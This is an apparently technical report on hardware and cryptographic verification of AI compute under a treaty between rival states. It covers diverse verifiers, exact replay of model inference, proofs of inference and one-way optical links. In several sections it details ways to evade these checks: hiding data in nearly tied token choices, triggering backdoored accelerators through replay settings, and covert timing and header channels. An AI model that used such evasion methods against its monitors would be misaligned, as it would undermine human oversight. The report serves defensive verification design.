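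The odds follow the same arithmetic as unanimous verdicts. If each chip has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the key has a 90% chance of staying safe with a single chip and a 99.9% chance with a group of three. As with unanimous verdicts, any chip can also block the work. Every group on the board has the same mix of manufacturers, so one corrupt manufacturer could stop all 40. Mavroudis and colleagues accept this because a chip that stops working is easier to find and replace than one that leaks unnoticed.

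The chips differ, but they all run the same program, and a trusted operator chooses and configures them. A mistake in the program could expose the key even if the chips are different. Rival states would have to remove both dependencies, for example by each programming its own chip.

Myst's protocols also cover only operations on keys, and rerunning an AI model takes much more computation. The protocols could still protect the key that signs the verifiers' results. If each party's chip held one share of that key and helped sign only when that party's verifier agreed, nobody could produce a validly signed verdict without all the parties.

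### Variants that no single input can defeat

Different chips don't protect against a bug in the software they all run. Cox and colleagues addressed this in 2006 by automatically generating two variants of a program, built so that certain attacks cannot work on both. One component copies every input to both variants, and a monitor compares their behavior. The method doesn't rely on secrets, so it works even if the attacker knows exactly how the variants differ.

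The first variation is in which memory addresses, the numbers that identify locations in a computer's memory, each variant uses. One variant uses only addresses that start with the bit 0, and the other uses only addresses that start with 1. To overwrite a particular location, an attacker has to give its address, which is invalid in one of the variants. That variant crashes, and the monitor stops the other before it can send anything out.

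The second variation puts a tag in front of every instruction, 10101010 in one variant and 01010101 in the other. If an attacker injects code, its tags are wrong for at least one variant, which will not run it.

The guarantee covers only attacks that supply a complete memory address and attacks that inject complete instructions. It also depends on two conditions:

- On normal inputs, the variants always remain in equivalent states.
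- Any input that compromises one variant puts another into a state that the monitor recognises as an alarm.

Cox and colleagues say that fully proving the first condition is rarely feasible for real software. They rely instead on informal arguments and on comparing the variants at each system call.

Many attacks fall outside the guarantee. An attacker might refer to a location by its distance from another, change an address without touching its first bit, or misuse code that is already in the program. Stopping some of these attacks may require further variations. In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues later added protection against a class of attacks that corrupt data. Both variants also depend on the same input copier, monitor, operating system and variant-making tool, so a flaw in any of these could undermine the protection.

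Running the variants on different kinds of processor would not give the same guarantee, because an attacker might write machine code that works on both. Cox and colleagues mention a winning entry in a 1984 programming contest whose bytes were valid code on two computers, the VAX and the PDP-11, and did something different on each. Different processors make such an attack harder, but it is hard to prove impossible.

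In tests on a web server under a light load, running two address variants increased response time by about 18%, and running two tagged variants increased it by 28%. Under a full load, the server handled 48% less traffic with the address variants and 63% less with the tagged variants, mainly because it had to do all the computing twice.

An earlier prototype ran the variants on separate machines. Harmless differences between the machines, such as in their clocks, could cause false alarms, and an attacker could use them to push the variants out of step. Cox and colleagues solved this by moving both variants onto one machine. Rival states can't do the same, because each wants its verifier on its own machine.

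### Separate development teams

Automatically produced variants inherit every mistake in the original program's logic, so if a screening program overlooks one kind of banned use, all its variants will too. A program written separately by a second team might catch it, and using a second team also makes it harder for one dishonest programmer to sabotage every verifier.

But separate teams may make the same mistakes. Cox and colleagues cite experiments in which independently written programs shared flaws, and a later section covers how often this happens. They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running two automatically produced variants of the Apache web server on Linux beside Microsoft's IIS server on Windows. The Apache pair would reliably catch the attacks that the variation covers, and comparison with IIS might reveal an attack on Apache's logic.

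Separate programs are also expensive, so the parties may want to share the most complicated parts. If they jointly write the software that judges whether a conversation breaks the rules and install it on all three verifiers, each party can read the code, but any mistake they all miss will produce the same wrong verdict on all three.

### Checking the compiler

Even a careful reading of a verifier's source code may not reveal what the program will do. A compiler translates the source into machine code, and a doctored compiler can add a backdoor as it does so. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that also recognised its own source code. Whenever it compiled a clean copy of itself, it put the malicious code back in.

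Reproducible builds are one check on this process. The parties use the same source code, compiler and settings, and remove sources of variation such as timestamps. Each party then builds the program on its own machines, and the resulting files should be identical bit for bit. If one party's build machine has inserted something, its file will differ from the others. Cankaya's trusted controllers can check that both rivals have signed a program before letting it run, and each rival could withhold its signature until it has reproduced the file.

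That does not help if everyone uses the same doctored compiler, because they will all get the same doctored file. David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling deals with this by bringing in a second, independent compiler. Call the suspect compiler A and the independent one T. The check works as follows:

1. Compile A's source code with T. The result should behave like A, although its machine code will look different because T produced it.
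2. Use this new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. Compile A's source code with the original A, and compare the file with the one from step 2.

If A is clean, the compilers used in steps 2 and 3 behave identically and compile the same source, so the files should be identical. A compiler like Thompson's would reinsert its backdoor in step 3 but not in step 2, and the files would differ. The backdoor would escape detection only if T carried matching malicious code. T can be slow and need not produce efficient programs, so each rival could supply its own.

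Neither check tests the chip or finds a backdoor that is visible in the source code but that reviewers have missed. The parties can use these checks and still compile their verifiers with different compilers. Each would share its source code and build settings with the others, who could then reproduce its compiled file.

### A small controller and a fast accelerator

A processor simple enough to trust is too slow to rerun a large AI model. Cankaya therefore splits each verifier into a small controller, which its owner can build and check thoroughly, and a commercial AI accelerator, which nobody has to trust. The accelerator does the heavy computing, and the controller handles the comparison.

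Suppose the inspected party claims that a certain model gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. The controller sends the model and the prompt to the accelerator but withholds the claimed answer. The accelerator runs the model and returns its result, and the controller compares the two answers. If a compromised accelerator had the claimed answer, it could return that answer without running the model. Without the claimed answer, it has to do the computation correctly to produce a match. It can still prevent a match by returning a wrong answer. It also has access to the model's weights, so it must stay inside the auditing environment.

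This arrangement doesn't diversify the accelerators if all the parties buy the same one. Even if their controllers have nothing in common, the same chip design would produce all three answers, so an accidental fault in its arithmetic could give the same wrong result three times.

A deliberate backdoor would also need access to the claimed answer, which the inspected party might be able to supply. That party provides the settings for the rerun, such as the software version and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). If the settings format leaves room for extra data, the party could hide a trigger and the claimed answer there. The trigger would activate the backdoor in all three accelerators, they would return the claimed answer, and the verifiers would agree on a false pass. A rigid format would make this harder, but accelerators of different designs would be a stronger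 defence.

One verifier might also run without an accelerator. Cankaya argues that an exact rerun does not require identical hardware, and has written an emulator that reproduces an accelerator's rounding in software. The emulator is an unoptimised proof of concept, but speed matters less for a verifier that reruns only a small sample.

### Zero-knowledge proofs as a second method

All the verifiers described so far replay the computation. A zero-knowledge proof is a different way to check the same claim. The inspected party's computers produce a proof that the committed model gave the committed output, and the inspecting party checks the proof without seeing the weights. Base pairs a TEE with such proofs because one flaw is unlikely to break both.

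The main objection has been the time needed to compute a proof. zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, and calls current methods impractical. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya instead counts one proof per request, because a single pass over the finished text can check all of its tokens.

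The 803-second figure is also out of date. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, two systems from 2026 are much faster. Solberg built one of them, and the other is Anthropic's FlashProve.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 13 billion | 32 billion | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Processor | A100 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 |
| Tokens per second | 2.6 | 44 | 111 |
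| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

At FlashProve's speed, proving 2,048 tokens takes about 18 seconds, compared with 803 for zkLLM, though FlashProve ran on a newer processor. An audit of 3,000 samples would have taken one processor almost 28 days with zkLLM and takes about eight hours with FlashProve, although each sample is at most 1,024 tokens long. Even so, a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the model takes to compute the same tokens.

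The two new systems prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices made in generating it and where it stopped. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token with a looser test. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short.

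Sable has greater coverage, but its proofs could expose a secret model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, a number that an audit of 3,000 samples a day would reach within a week. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, but one commitment to a model can serve at most 688,127 batches, which would last the same audit about 15 years at 24 samples a batch. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a version without such a limit, which needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model of this size.

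The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) is a much faster alternative. It commits to a whole run of a model in 5.8 milliseconds, and the check takes 12 milliseconds. But it reveals more, because each proof contains some of the model's weights and internal values. A state with a secret model would therefore have to keep the proofs inside the auditing environment.

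Proofs and replay have different weaknesses. A compromised accelerator can corrupt a replay, but it can't forge a valid proof unless the proof system has a flaw. Sable, for example, works with remainders after division by a prime number of about 2.1 billion. Two different numbers can leave the same remainder, so a cheat could swap one for the other unless the system also proves that every number stays within set limits. Solberg builds such limits into every step. If one were missing, a proof of a false output might pass, but a replay would still expose the error.

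Anthropic proved in Lean, a system for computer-checked mathematics, that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but it has only tested the programs that implement it, so they could still contain bugs. The parties can reduce this risk by each writing their own program for checking proofs. Sable's checker takes 19 seconds to check a 4,096-token proof on one ordinary processor core, so it does not need an accelerator.

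A valid proof shows that a particular model produced a particular output, but not that the use was permitted. To replace the verifiers entirely, the parties would also have to prove the screening software's result, and that software may itself be a large AI model.

A more immediate problem is that these systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while data centres usually run models with floating-point numbers, rounding at each step. Sable and FlashProve first convert the model to a whole-number version. In Solberg's tests, the most likely next token differed between Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the original at about one position in seven. Unless the data centre runs the converted model for its users, a proof and a replay will often give different results even when both are done honestly.

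## Making separate verifiers give identical answers

Verifiers with different internals are less likely to share a flaw but more likely to disagree, even when all of them are honest, and under a unanimous rule each disagreement blocks a result. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often a replay differs from the original when nobody takes special precautions. They replayed requests to four language models with the same random seed, and only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed. But a response can contain hundreds of tokens, so 41% to 87% of responses had at least one difference. At those rates, an audit that demanded exact matches for 3,000 responses would produce at least 1,200 disputes, which would make real cheating hard to find.

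### Why the order of addition matters

The differences come from rounding. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and drop the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, so it is lost. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1.

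An AI model mostly computes sums of this kind, each with up to thousands of terms, and a chip divides the work among many cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with rows of four numbers. If a chip has only one row to add, it splits the row between two cores to keep both busy and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four rows, each core takes whole rows and calculates ((a + b) + c) + d. The number of rows depends on the batch size, so the answer to one person's question can depend on how busy the server is.

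The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change much of an answer. A model gives every possible next token a score, and if the top two are almost tied, a change in the last digit can swap them. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer diverges. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which one large model was given the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the token with the highest score.

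Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced the differences to several causes, including these three:

- **Chips.** Different A100 cards gave identical results, and so did the H100 and H200, which share the same matrix circuits. The A100 and H100 differed because their circuits group the numbers differently.
- **Kernels.** These are the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of Nvidia's CUDA software changed which kernels ran, and shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.
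- **Batch size.** Adding other requests to a batch usually changed the results for the first one. What those other requests said made no difference.

### What an exact replay needs

None of these differences is random. When Cankaya kept the conditions fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, with one exception. Some kernels for models with compressed weights let the cores add their results in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. Without such kernels, a verifier can reproduce the rounding exactly if it knows five things:

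1. the chip model
2. the exact weights, in the number format the data centre uses
3. the parallel layout, meaning how the model is divided among chips
4. the software versions, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size at each step

The operator chooses the first four when it sets up the service, and they normally stay the same while the model runs. The batch size keeps changing as requests arrive and finish, so the server has to log it as one whole number per step. The verifier also needs the random seed and sampling settings to reproduce the choice of tokens.

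For some servers, the list is too short. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM, a widely used program for running models, with an 8-billion-parameter model. Splitting a prompt into chunks of different sizes changed the scores in 41 of 90 comparisons, and reusing stored work from an earlier prompt changed them in 11 of 14. Cankaya covers part of this by requiring a server that processes prompts and generates answers in the same step to also log the stage and length of each request. The inspected party would also have to log its other scheduling choices or keep them fixed.

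A complete log also makes some lies detectable. If the data centre adds undeclared requests to a batch, the logged batch size will be wrong and the replay will often fail to match. The replay can still match because some batch sizes give identical results, especially when the model is processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

### Fixing the order of operations

One way to get identical answers is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps, part of a system for settling disputes between computers that return different results. A matrix multiplication consists of three nested loops. The first two go through the rows and columns of the result, and the chip can run these in any order. The third adds up the products for a single entry, and RepOps always runs it from first to last. Many cores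 can still work at once, each on different entries.

With RepOps, large matrix multiplications took about 35% longer than with standard software on one chip and 60% to 70% longer on another. Running a 1-billion-parameter model took 58% longer on an A100 and 218% longer on the older T4, and an 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer on an A100. At the A100 slowdowns for these two models, a data centre that used RepOps for all its work would lose between a third and a half of its capacity. RepOps also supports only models that fit on a single chip, and only 32-bit numbers, while most large models use shorter ones.

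An earlier method, from Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), computes with extra digits and then rounds them off. The first computer records which way it rounded numbers that could easily have gone either way, so that the second can round them the same way. Arun and colleagues point out that the method fails if an error spreads beyond the extra digits.

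Batch-invariant kernels are a more limited fix. They add numbers in the same order for every batch size, but only on one type of chip. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Cankaya estimates that Thinking Machines Lab's original kernels reduce throughput by about 20%, while Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. In one of their tests, a single generation step went from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needs a repeatable answer can slow its whole batch by 56%. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids most of the slowdown by filling every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so that the fast standard kernels always add in the same order. With CoRun, the same step takes 32.6 milliseconds.

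The parties would also have to test any software that its makers describe as deterministic. Qin and colleagues tested four such configurations of vLLM and a rival program, SGLang. With the model Gemma 3, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. Their own system, Vosti, comes with computer-checked proofs and matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than vLLM's normal mode.

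### Imitating the original chip

A verifier can instead imitate the data centre's arithmetic, which lets the data centre keep its normal software. Cankaya's emulator does this for Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. Building it involved three main tasks:

- **Matrix circuits.** An A100 adds eight products and a running total at once. It lines them up with the largest, cuts off any bits that fall outside a fixed window, and adds the rest as whole numbers. The emulator follows the same steps.
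- **Special functions.** Chips approximate functions such as exponentials with built-in tables. Cankaya fed every possible 32-bit input to a real chip and stored the answers, which take up 4 gigabytes for one function.
- **Choice of kernel.** Nvidia's software picks a kernel for each size of matrix, with no obvious pattern, so Cankaya catalogued its choices.

Cankaya tested the emulator on a 4-billion-parameter model. It predicted every bit of one of the model's two main kinds of block on four types of chip. It also matched all 71 million values of the other kind, the attention block, on an A100, and matched the complete model on an A100 with short inputs. The only remaining errors were on the H100, where Nvidia's software sometimes used an undocumented kernel for short inputs. The emulator got 37.9% of the values in one operation wrong with 100 tokens, but made no errors with 250.

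The emulator does not yet cover training, chips from other makers, or the mixture-of-experts models that most leading developers use, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Cankaya expects it to work for these models too because they use the same basic operations.

The data centre's only extra work is keeping the log. Cankaya estimates the computing power verifiers would need to replay 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The basic arithmetic would keep about three server processors busy, and emulation would take at least ten times as many.

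Emulation lets one verifier use the same type of chip as the data centre and another use a different supplier's processor, and both can still give the same answer. To avoid sharing bugs, each party could write its own emulator and test that its output matches a real chip's bit for bit. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes another emulator, which reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplication but not yet attention.

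Exact replay also makes the comparison simple. The inspected party can commit to a hash of one internal value from late in the computation, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks whether the two match. Changing a single bit of the value almost certainly changes the hash.

### Accepting small differences

The third option is to accept any difference that rounding could plausibly explain. DiFR does this for the tokens in an answer. To choose a token, many servers add a random number to each token's score and pick the highest total. If the verifier has the seed, it can generate the same random numbers, so in an honest run only rounding can change the winner. For each token, it calculates

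δ = (total for the verifier's own choice) − (total for the claimed token)

δ is zero if the two tokens are the same, and small if rounding has swapped two nearly tied tokens. A different model tends to produce larger values. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

In DiFR's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could reliably detect that a server had compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, without adding overhead for the server. Two tokens were enough if the server also saved a short fingerprint of its internal values, which took about 7 bytes per token in the hardest case.

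But tolerance works less well when the verifiers use different chips. For one 30-billion-parameter model, DiFR needed a wider threshold to cover honest runs on both the A100 and H200. Its standard score then could not reliably detect a small change in how randomly the server chose tokens, although it could when the chips matched. Cankaya found a similar limit when replaying A100 results on an H100 without emulation. Changing the batch size produced differences only 1.03 to 1.08 times as large as those between the chips, so undeclared requests in a batch would go unnoticed.

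Honest verifiers can disagree even when they use the same threshold. If the threshold is 5 and two verifiers calculate scores of 4.99 and 5.01, one will return a pass and the other a fail. Verifiers could prevent this by all using RepOps or all emulating the same chip. Their scores would then be identical, and they would need the threshold only when comparing their replay with the data centre's record.

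DiFR also has the verifier process the claimed answer in one pass, which is faster than generating it again. In Cankaya's split design, this would show the accelerator the answer that the controller is supposed to withhold. A compromised accelerator could then invent scores that fit that answer.

### How much data tolerance lets through

Anyone who controls the server can use the tolerance to send hidden messages. Wherever the verifier would accept either of two tokens, the choice between them can carry one bit. Under a treaty, the inspected party could use this to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* makes the general point that the better an honest replay predicts each token, the less room there is for hidden data.

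Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated an upper limit on this leak in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. In their experiments, rounding left the next token undetermined in about 2% of cases. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, their checks cut the information a server could hide to less than 0.5% of what it could send unchecked.

Cankaya and colleagues work out what this means for a large data centre. The model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a free choice of token carries log₂ 151,936, or about 17 bits. Half a percent of that is just under 0.1 bits. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

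200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At 40 Mbit/s, a 1-terabyte model would take about 2.3 days to leak, compared with about 20 minutes without any checks. That rate is a worst case, in which every chip is fully occupied and the cheat controls every answer. Rinberg and colleagues estimate more than 200 days for a model of the same size because they assume only about a terabyte of traffic a day.

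A verifier can lower the limit by combining evidence from many responses, but a careful attacker can still hide some data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the seed and changes only tokens that are nearly tied. For one model, they caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 responses. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they had not caught a leak of 0.03 bits per token after 250 responses. In the same data centre, that leak would be about 12 Mbit/s, although longer monitoring might detect it.

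Newer deterministic kernels could remove most of this freedom. Cankaya and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V4, a large model whose developers published batch-invariant kernels in April 2026 and reported little loss of speed. With such kernels, a replay on the same type of chip should match the original exactly, so the 0.1 bits per token would fall towards zero. Other hidden channels would remain, but they are much smaller. For example, the inspected party could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures in the middle of answers.

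However, batch-invariant kernels give the same output whatever the batch size, so verifiers can't use the output to detect whether the data centre added undeclared requests. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could instead require kernels whose rounding depends on whatever the parties want to check. Where hidden work is the main concern, ordinary kernels with a logged batch size are therefore the better choice, provided that the verifiers can replay them exactly.

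### Choosing a verdict format

Even if the replays match, the verifiers' reports may differ. A report format with few possible values makes agreement more likely. Verifiers that calculate scores of 0.7312 and 0.7313 will disagree if they report the scores, but agree if they report only whether the score is below 0.8. Such a format suits questions with an exact answer, such as whether a replay matches, better than questions that need judgement, such as whether a conversation breaks a rule.

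Allowing fewer possible values also limits how much secret information a verdict can carry, because a verdict with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits. The table shows this limit for an audit of 3,000 records.

| Verdict format | Most it can leak |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail for the whole audit | 1 bit |
| Pass, fail or no result | 1.6 bits |
| A whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits |
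| A list of ten suspect records, in numerical order | 94 bits |
| A list of ten suspect records, in any order | 115 bits |
| Pass or fail for each record | 3,000 bits |

The two lists name the same records, but letting a verifier choose the order adds about 22 bits and could make two honest verifiers produce different files. Requiring numerical order solves both problems. For the same reasons, the parties should fix the length of the verdict and leave out timestamps, comments and decimal fractions.

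A single pass or fail verdict is of little use to investigators because it does not identify the record that caused a failure. The verifiers could release only the overall verdict and keep a detailed list inside the auditing environment, where investigators can consult it.

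## Comparing the verdicts and controlling what is released

Once the verifiers can reach identical verdicts, a mechanism has to compare them and release the result from the room. A party that controlled this step could undo the protection that separate devices provide. To prevent that, Cankaya's design relies mainly on simple optical parts, both when the verdict leaves the room and earlier, when the data centre commits to its records.

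### Following one request through an audit

Suppose a user asks the data centre's model a question. Cankaya traces what happens to such a request. The first four steps run continuously:

1. The question enters a group of servers over a network link, and the answer leaves over the same link. A network tap, a device that copies traffic, picks up both, mixed with file transfers and other users' requests.
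2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data. It does not interpret the contents.
3. The hashes go to both parties, which store them and note when they arrived. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message.
4. The inspected party recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes cover which requests.

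The audit itself can come much later:

5. The inspecting party picks some of the stored hashes at random and sends this challenge into the auditing environment over a one-way link.
6. The inspected party supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the settings for the replay. Splitters deliver the same signal to at least three verifiers.
7. Each verifier hashes the traffic and checks the result against the challenged hashes. It then reassembles the packets into a question and an answer and checks these against the manifest.
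8. Each verifier replays the request and checks that it gets the recorded answer.
9. Each verifier screens the request for compliance. It checks, for example, whether the model is on the approved list and whether the answer served a banned purpose.
10. The verifiers compare verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.
11. An agreed result goes to both parties. If there is no problem, it contains only the hashes that the inspecting party asked about. If there is one, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious records.

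Because the tap ignores the contents, its hashes don't line up with requests. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If the model produces one answer of 120 tokens and another of 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If that hash is challenged, the inspected party has to supply both requests, which it identifies using the manifest. The verifiers check the manifest against the traffic, so nobody has to trust it.

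The inspected party must store all this traffic for as long as the agreement requires. For a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, Cankaya and colleagues put the upper limit at about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The parties can then screen old records again as software improves, so a cheater has to disguise a banned request well enough to evade future software too.

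The table shows who relies on each part and how the others check it.

| Part | Who relies on it | How others check it |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Inspecting party | The inspected party recomputes every hash |
| Re-emitter on the way out | Inspected party | The inspecting party's device compares what went in with what came out |
| Each party's verifier | The party that supplied it | The other parties compare its verdict with their own |
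| AI accelerators for the replay | Nobody | Each verifier's controller compares the result with the record |
| Manifest and replay settings | Nobody | The verifiers test them against the hashes and the replay |
| Splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Everyone | Both rivals inspect them |

### Splitters, one-way links and re-emission

The parts that everyone relies on have no digital logic. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one passes into the other. An inspector can examine it under a microscope. A thorough inspection might destroy it, so Cankaya suggests making such parts easy to swap, so that either party can send one to a laboratory at short notice.

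A splitter guarantees that every verifier gets the same light, but their receivers may read it differently. A dim pulse might register as a 1 on one receiver and a 0 on another, and the inspected party could send such pulses on purpose to make the verifiers disagree. The hash check in step 7 limits the damage, because a verifier that misreads even one bit will find that the record doesn't match its commitment. It can then ask for the record again instead of returning a wrong verdict.

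One-way links matter most where the challenge enters the room, because a two-way link there would let the inspecting party's verifier send secrets back to that party. An optical isolator, which telecoms engineers use to protect lasers from reflected light, lets light through in only one direction. But it works only for certain wavelengths, so Cankaya adds two more safeguards. The sending device has no receiver, and the receiving device has no laser. The inspected party also places splitters on both sides of the isolator to watch for light travelling the wrong way.

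The outgoing signal can carry information outside its bits, so watching a copy of it is not enough. The inspecting party's device could encode information in the light's wavelength or polarisation, which the inspected party's receiver might not measure, or in the gaps between packets. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* cites a theoretical limit of about 82,000 bits per second for messages hidden in packet timing on a 1-gigabit link. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about three milliseconds.

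Re-emission removes these signals. A device that the inspected party controls receives the light, converts it into electrical bits, and sends only the bits out again with its own laser. The device also sends messages in batches or at random times, which erases the original timing.

The inspecting party now has to worry that the re-emitter will change a fail into a pass. Another splitter, placed after the re-emitter, therefore sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the inspecting party's device, which compares the copy with the signal it sent to detect any changes. The inspected party can still see everything that leaves.

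### Getting a warning out of the room

That last check has a gap, because the inspecting party's device is in a sealed room and can send messages out only through the re-emitter. If the device finds that the re-emitter has changed its verdict, it has no other way to report the change. Cankaya raises a similar problem with the network taps, and leaves open what kind of alarm channel could withstand a hostile state.

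The parties could do without an alarm by making the verdict impossible to forge. Before each audit, the inspecting party would load its verifier with two long random codes, one meaning pass and the other fail, and give the inspected party the hash of each. The verifier would report its verdict by releasing one of the codes. The re-emitter could check that the code matched one of the two hashes, which would limit the message to one bit. But it could not work out the other code from its hash, so it could not turn a fail into a pass. Cryptographers call this a one-time signature. A longer verdict would need a pair of codes for every bit.

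The inspected party could still discard the message, but the release rule already treats a missing result as grounds for an investigation. The taps send a constant stream of hashes, and Cankaya suggests that they also sign a running summary of everything they have sent. If the inspected party drops a hash, the summary won't match the hashes the inspecting party received.

### The Secure Gateway Device

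The most detailed design that uses these parts is the Secure Gateway Device, the boundary device mentioned earlier, which Cankaya and colleagues first published in April 2026. It serves as the tap in steps 1 to 4. It must protect the inspected party's secrets from the inspecting party and stop the inspected party from smuggling out the results of undeclared work.

The device protects the secrets with the same cross-check that the verifiers use. The inspecting party's processor hashes each group of packets and sends the hash out over a fibre. A splitter gives a copy to the inspected party, which recomputes the hash from its own record of the traffic. Each group has only one correct hash, so the inspected party would immediately detect a processor that tried to send anything else. The hash then passes through a re-emitter that the inspected party controls, and the inspecting party's processor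 checks what comes out.

A correct hash can still give away a secret if its input is easy to guess. Suppose each hash covered one packet containing one token and nothing else unpredictable. A model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so the inspecting party could hash every possible packet in advance and look up each answer token by token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip making 200 trillion guesses a second could recover any sequence of three tokens within a month, or about six if only 1,000 tokens were likely at each position. They recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each packet or covering many packets with each hash, since guessing is infeasible at 100 packets per hash.

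Smuggling is harder to stop because the hashes cover only the contents of packets. Each packet also has a header with routing information, and the sender can freely choose the values of some header fields. For example, when the data centre opens a connection, it picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can carry nearly 15 bits. At 1,000 new connections a second, that adds up to about 160 megabytes a day.

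A component called an active warden overwrites these fields. It can fill some of them with zeros, but others have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connections. Anyone who chose the random values alone could use them to send messages, so the two parties generate them together. Like the chips in Myst, each party's device commits to a random number before either reveals its own. The devices then combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

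The devices prepare these values in bulk so that packets don't have to wait, and both watch the warden's output to check that it uses the right ones. The parties could choose which hashes to audit in the same way, so that the inspecting party could not use its choice of challenges to send hidden instructions to its own verifier.

The warden also holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. With a 10-millisecond schedule on a 100-gigabit link, the data centre could still signal about 19 bits per batch by varying the number of packets. It could signal far more through their order, since twenty packets from different connections can leave in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, enough for 61 bits. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose that the warden send a fixed number of packets per connection, in a fixed order.

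They have tested the design only in the Python simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second. A simulation can test the rules for hashing and rewriting packets, but not whether a real laser or splitter leaks. Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to hashing. In the worst case, their 100,000-chip data centre would send 320 gigabits per second, and they estimate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second. The warden is harder to build because it must track every open connection. The most advanced one Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch, and nobody has built one with its logic fixed in hardware.

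The device also does not limit what the data centre can receive, so an outsider could start an undeclared computation by hiding instructions in an ordinary-looking prompt. The device would only make it hard to get the results out.

### The comparator as a single point of failure

Most redundant systems have one component that compares the results, such as the controller in SAFER PATH or the monitor in N-Variant Systems. If all the verdicts pass through this comparator, an attacker can corrupt it instead of the verifiers. In the earlier example with three verifiers, unanimity cut the risk of a wrong verdict to one in a million. If the comparator has even a 0.1% chance of being compromised, that risk rises to about one in a thousand.

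One option is a shared comparator that is simple enough for everyone to inspect. Cankaya notes that the nuclear laboratories' attempts at mutually trusted electronics failed for anything more complex than extremely minimal chips, but comparing two bits is about as simple as a task can be. For a pass-or-fail verdict, the comparator could be three switches in series. Each verifier would close its switch to report a pass, and current would flow only if all three were closed. A second set of switches would report a fail. Inspectors could check such a circuit by eye, although guards would still have to watch it. But a verdict that lists suspect hashes needs memory and much more logic, which brings back the problem of proving that a chip contains nothing hidden.

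Alternatively, each party can compare the verdicts for itself. Cankaya calls for splitting and comparing all outputs before they leave the room, but does not settle which device finally opens the gate. The parts described above would let the parties divide the job:

- **The inspected party's comparator controls the re-emitter.** It forwards a result only if its own verifier has produced the same one, so a rigged foreign device can't send out secrets or a false accusation.
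- **The inspecting party does its comparison outside the room.** It accepts a result only if it comes with the right code from its own verifier and, if the rule requires it, from the third party's. The inspected party therefore can't invent a pass.

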